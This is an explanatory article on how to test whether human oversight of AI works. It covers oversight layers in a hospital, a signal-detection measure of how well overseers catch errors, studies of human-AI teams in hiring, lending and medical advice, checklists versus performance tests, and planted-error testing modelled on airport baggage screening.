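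These checks take fairly little effort, and they can expose oversight that has no chance of working. For example, even a skilled radiologist's oversight fails if corrections never reach the emergency doctor. But Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the setting. A radiologist could pass all four checks and still miss a third of the software's errors, so the inspector also needs to measure results.

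### Three layers in one hospital

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that effective oversight often needs at least three layers, and applies them to head scans like these.

In the real-time layer, the radiologist compares the software's finding with the scan and the patient's history, and can reject the finding before it does harm. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns across many patients. They can have the software retrained, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it. In the compliance layer, compliance officers and regulators check that the hospital and the manufacturer follow the law, their contracts and the software's approved use. Regulators can order changes or withdraw approval.

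Suppose the hospital scans 1,000 heads a month and 80 show bleeding. The software normally misses four of the 80, but after an update to the scanner it misses 12. Each of the hospital's ten radiologists used to see a miss every two or three months and now sees about one a month, which she could easily attribute to chance. A senior radiologist who sees all 12 together has much better evidence that the software has got worse, because otherwise 12 or more misses would occur in fewer than one month in 1,000.

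But she can only count misses that somebody recorded. If the radiologists correct their reports without logging the disagreement, the real-time layer protects those patients, but the systemic layer has no record of those misses. If the radiologist misses the same bleed as the software, neither layer detects it until the patient gets worse or somebody rereads the scan.

Each layer therefore needs its own test. The hospital can measure the radiologists' catch rate and false override rate. It could add a simulated decline in performance to the senior staff's monthly figures and see how long they take to act. It could also check whether anyone carried out the last change the compliance officers ordered.

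Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore reveal gaps in a plan, but the researchers didn't test whether hospitals or employers that use it prevent more harm.

### The ability to spot errors and the readiness to act

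An overseer may leave a wrong output alone because she can't tell that it is wrong, or because she has doubts but wants more evidence before she intervenes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating these two problems with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise. They call the ability to detect errors "sensitivity" (not the same as a medical test's sensitivity) and the readiness to report them "response bias".

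A common measure of the ability is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84. Someone who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, no matter how often they intervene. The formula assumes the evidence of error follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs.

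Suppose four radiologists each review 10,000 outputs from the same software, and 500 of each 10,000 are wrong.

| | Anna | Beth | Clara | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 500 | 400 | 100 | 250 | 475 |
| Correct outputs spoiled, out of 9,500 | 100 | 400 | 8 | 631 |
| Override rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Errors left | 200 | 800 | 258 | 656 |
| d′ | 3.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

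Like the two invented hospitals in the radiology example, Anna and Beth have the same override rate but different catch rates, 80% for Anna and 20% for Beth. Anna's review removes more than half of the errors, while Beth's adds more errors than it removes. A hospital that looked only at override rates would probably worry most about Dina.

Anna, Clara and Dina are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but Clara needs more evidence than Anna before she intervenes, and Dina needs less. If missing an error does as much harm as spoiling a correct output, Anna does best. If missing an error does ten times as much harm, Dina does best. Her 25 missed errors and 631 spoiled outputs then do as much harm as 881 spoiled outputs, compared with 1,100 for Anna and 2,508 for Clara.

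The remedies for Beth and Clara also differ. Beth may need training, more time or a clearer display. Telling her to intervene more often would mostly add false overrides. Clara already recognises the errors, so the hospital should find out what makes her hesitate.

Researchers already use this approach. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments on how the design of information affects people's ability to check what software has extracted. The approach is harder to apply to unfairness, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, because somebody must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can judge which overrides were right.

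### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This is a harder test than the one in many studies, which compare people who use AI with people who don't. The paper covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

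The comparison is reported as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by how much results typically vary. A positive figure means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
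| With the better, when creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| With the better, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| With the better, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If results follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 puts the average combined result at about the 41st percentile of results from the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. People usually did better with AI's help, but when the AI alone was better than they were, involving them usually made its results worse. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text or images, although that gain might be due to chance. Most oversight means accepting or rejecting an output, which is the kind of task where combinations did worse.

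Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which people got advice from AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, so they made 31 errors per 100 reviews where the AI alone would have made 27. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, so they made only 10 errors per 100 birds, compared with the AI's 27. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so a regulator couldn't have predicted from its accuracy whether human review would help.

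Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If that's right, a regulator could start by testing overseers on the task without the AI. If they do much worse than the software, the regulator should want strong evidence that they can correct it before relying on them to do so. As AI systems improve, they will probably outperform their overseers at more tasks.

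The experiments measured average performance, so they are weak evidence about overseers whose main job is to prevent rare disasters. The participants included doctors, students and people doing online piecework, and the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to how well oversight would work in any one hospital.

Neither explanations nor confidence levels from the AI made a significant difference on average. The division of labour might matter more, since in over 95% of the cases a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Sterz and colleagues describe an alternative in which the software offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This has improved accuracy in some tasks, but nobody reviews the single answers,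 so a test should also count how many of those are wrong.

### Hiring and lending decisions by professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each one looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

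The applicants were real people. In an earlier stage, they had added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for work, and decided how much of an investment to pay back, which stood for repaying a loan. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Some professionals decided alone. Others got recommendations from either a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told those given a system how it worked, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

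The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the generic one. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and the professionals could act on these preferences by overriding the fair system's advice. A regulator who tested the fair system without the professionals would have found that it ignored nationality and might have wrongly assumed that the final decisions did too.

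The professionals who followed the generic system knew it could discriminate, but they may have thought following it would earn them more. In the researchers' tests, the generic hiring system was 91% accurate and the fair one 85%, although neither was checked on separate test data. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the professionals' intentions may not have fitted the job of preventing discrimination. An employer could change this by judging their work partly on fairness.

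The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would help because a person choosing between two applicants can't see a pattern that appears over hundreds of choices. The experiment involved only a few euros and no real jobs or loans, so discrimination at a real bank could be more or less severe.

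### Medical chatbots in the hands of the public

The randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how far people's results can fall below those of the AI system they are using. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

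When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than participants who didn't use the models.

The conversations suggest this happened because people often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick out a relevant condition when a model suggested it among several others. The participants weren't trained overseers, but they were the only people who could notice a bad answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but the results didn't reliably predict how real people would do. A developer therefore can't test oversight just by having an AI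 system play the overseer.

The study used models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, which could narrow the gap, but showing that would require another trial with people.

### Checklists and performance tests

The EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify how to measure it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance. An auditor using a checklist asks whether overseers know about automation bias and have had training, and whether there is a stop button. Researchers running a performance test watch overseers work with the system and measure whether they notice its errors and override the outputs they should.

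A checklist costs little, and an auditor can use much the same one in many organisations. But the hiring and lending experiment would have passed a checklist item on warning overseers, and the warning didn't stop the discrimination. Experience on the job doesn't prove skill either. Researchers reported in The Parliament Magazine that people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after they had used it repeatedly and been told how it worked.

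Relying on checklists could also mislead the public. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, even though the human may add nothing. Patients told that a doctor checks every scan may trust the result more, whether or not the doctor catches errors.

Performance tests address the more important question but are harder to run. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that the tests require people who can design them and interpret the results, and that one hospital's results may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the tests, for example after every software update or change of staff. Small firms might struggle to pay for them. However, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a firm can justify it afterwards.

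They suggest combining checklists with performance tests, for example by adding a test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. A regulator could also choose between them based on the type of claim. An inspector can see whether a stop button exists and works, so a checklist is enough for that. If a hospital claims that its radiologists catch the software's errors, and relies on this to keep patients safe, it should have to test the claim.

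Failing the test also needs to have consequences. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. For this to work, the regulator would have to set the required result before the test.

Providers and deployers can share the work of testing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the Act's division of responsibility for automation bias between the two as asymmetric. A provider can develop the test cases once and share them with every hospital that buys its software. Each hospital can then run them with its own radiologists at their usual pace.

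### Planted errors at airports and elsewhere

Airports already test baggage screeners this way during ordinary work. Real weapons are too rare to reveal much about which screeners miss them, so airports use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag.

If the screener reports the threat, the system tells her it was a test and records a success. If she clears the bag, it tells her she missed a fake threat. She then checks the bag without the fake image, in case it contains a real threat. A screener who finds 160 of 200 fake threats has a measured catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 85%. The airport must separately count how often she stops harmless bags, because someone who stopped every bag would find every fake.

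The method works because the fake weapon's location is known exactly and missing the fake doesn't put a weapon on a plane. A hospital could do something similar by mixing old scans into a radiologist's list, some with a deliberately wrong finding from the software. The hospital would need to use scans with known outcomes and remove them before anyone acted on her report.

Putting a false all-clear on the scan of a patient awaiting treatment would be unsafe. Even if the system were set to correct it a minute later, the correction might fail or the patient might already have gone home. A false alarm can also do harm by pulling a surgical team away from another patient. Nobody should make a driverless car ignore a real pedestrian on a public road to test whether its operator brakes, but a company can run this test in a simulator or with a dummy on a closed track.

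Planted errors can also be safe but uninformative. If every test scan lacks earlier records, radiologists will soon learn to recognise the tests. If the errors are too obvious, the catch rate will be higher than it would be for real errors. The test covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to plant, so a radiologist who scores well on small bleeds might still miss a fault that swaps two patients' scans.

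A test with too many planted errors could make overseers look much better than they are, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors continually might keep overseers more alert, but the hospital couldn't assume that they would catch the same share of errors if it stopped planting them.

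### What testing costs when errors are rare

Planting errors can save a lot of work. Suppose the head scan software is wrong once in 1,000 scans, and checking a scan takes ten minutes. To find 100 natural errors, experts would have to recheck about 100,000 scans, which would take one person about ten years. A test with 100 planted errors and 900 correct findings would take each radiologist about 167 hours. A hospital could divide the test among several radiologists, but it would then learn little about each one.

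Measuring false overrides is harder. In 100,000 scans, radiologists with a catch rate of 80% would correct 80 of the 100 errors. They reduce total errors only if they wrongly change fewer than 80 of the 99,900 correct findings, or about 0.08%. To show this at 95% confidence, they would have to review about 3,750 correct findings without wrongly changing any, which would take 625 hours. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, the limit rises to 0.8%, and about 375 findings would be enough.

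Several hospitals could share these costs if their radiologists, patients and workloads were similar. The hospitals could repeat a small part of the test every few months and the whole test after a major change. The expense would be easier to justify for software that looks for bleeding in the brain than for software that sorts appointment letters.

### Tasks that people can't check

Some tasks have no agreed right answer, so planted errors can't test how well people do them. A bank could give staff an application with somebody else's income on it and count how many notice. That wouldn't show whether they would decide a borderline application fairly, because people may disagree about what is fair. The bank could still check whether staff decide differently when only the applicant's gender or nationality changes.

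Other tasks move too fast for a person to oversee, or produce output too difficult for anyone available to judge. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, which may need limits that developers set before use. A developer could test such a limit by having an agent on a closed network try to send data to a forbidden address. This would show whether the limit blocks that attempt, but not whether a human could have stopped it.

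People can sometimes check an AI's result even when they can't follow its work. A programmer who doesn't understand a long AI-written program can run it on 1,000 examples with known answers. If it passes them all, its failure rate on similar examples is probably below 0.3%, but it might still do something harmful that the examples never trigger. If nobody can check the work or the result, the regulator should judge the system as if it had no overseer.
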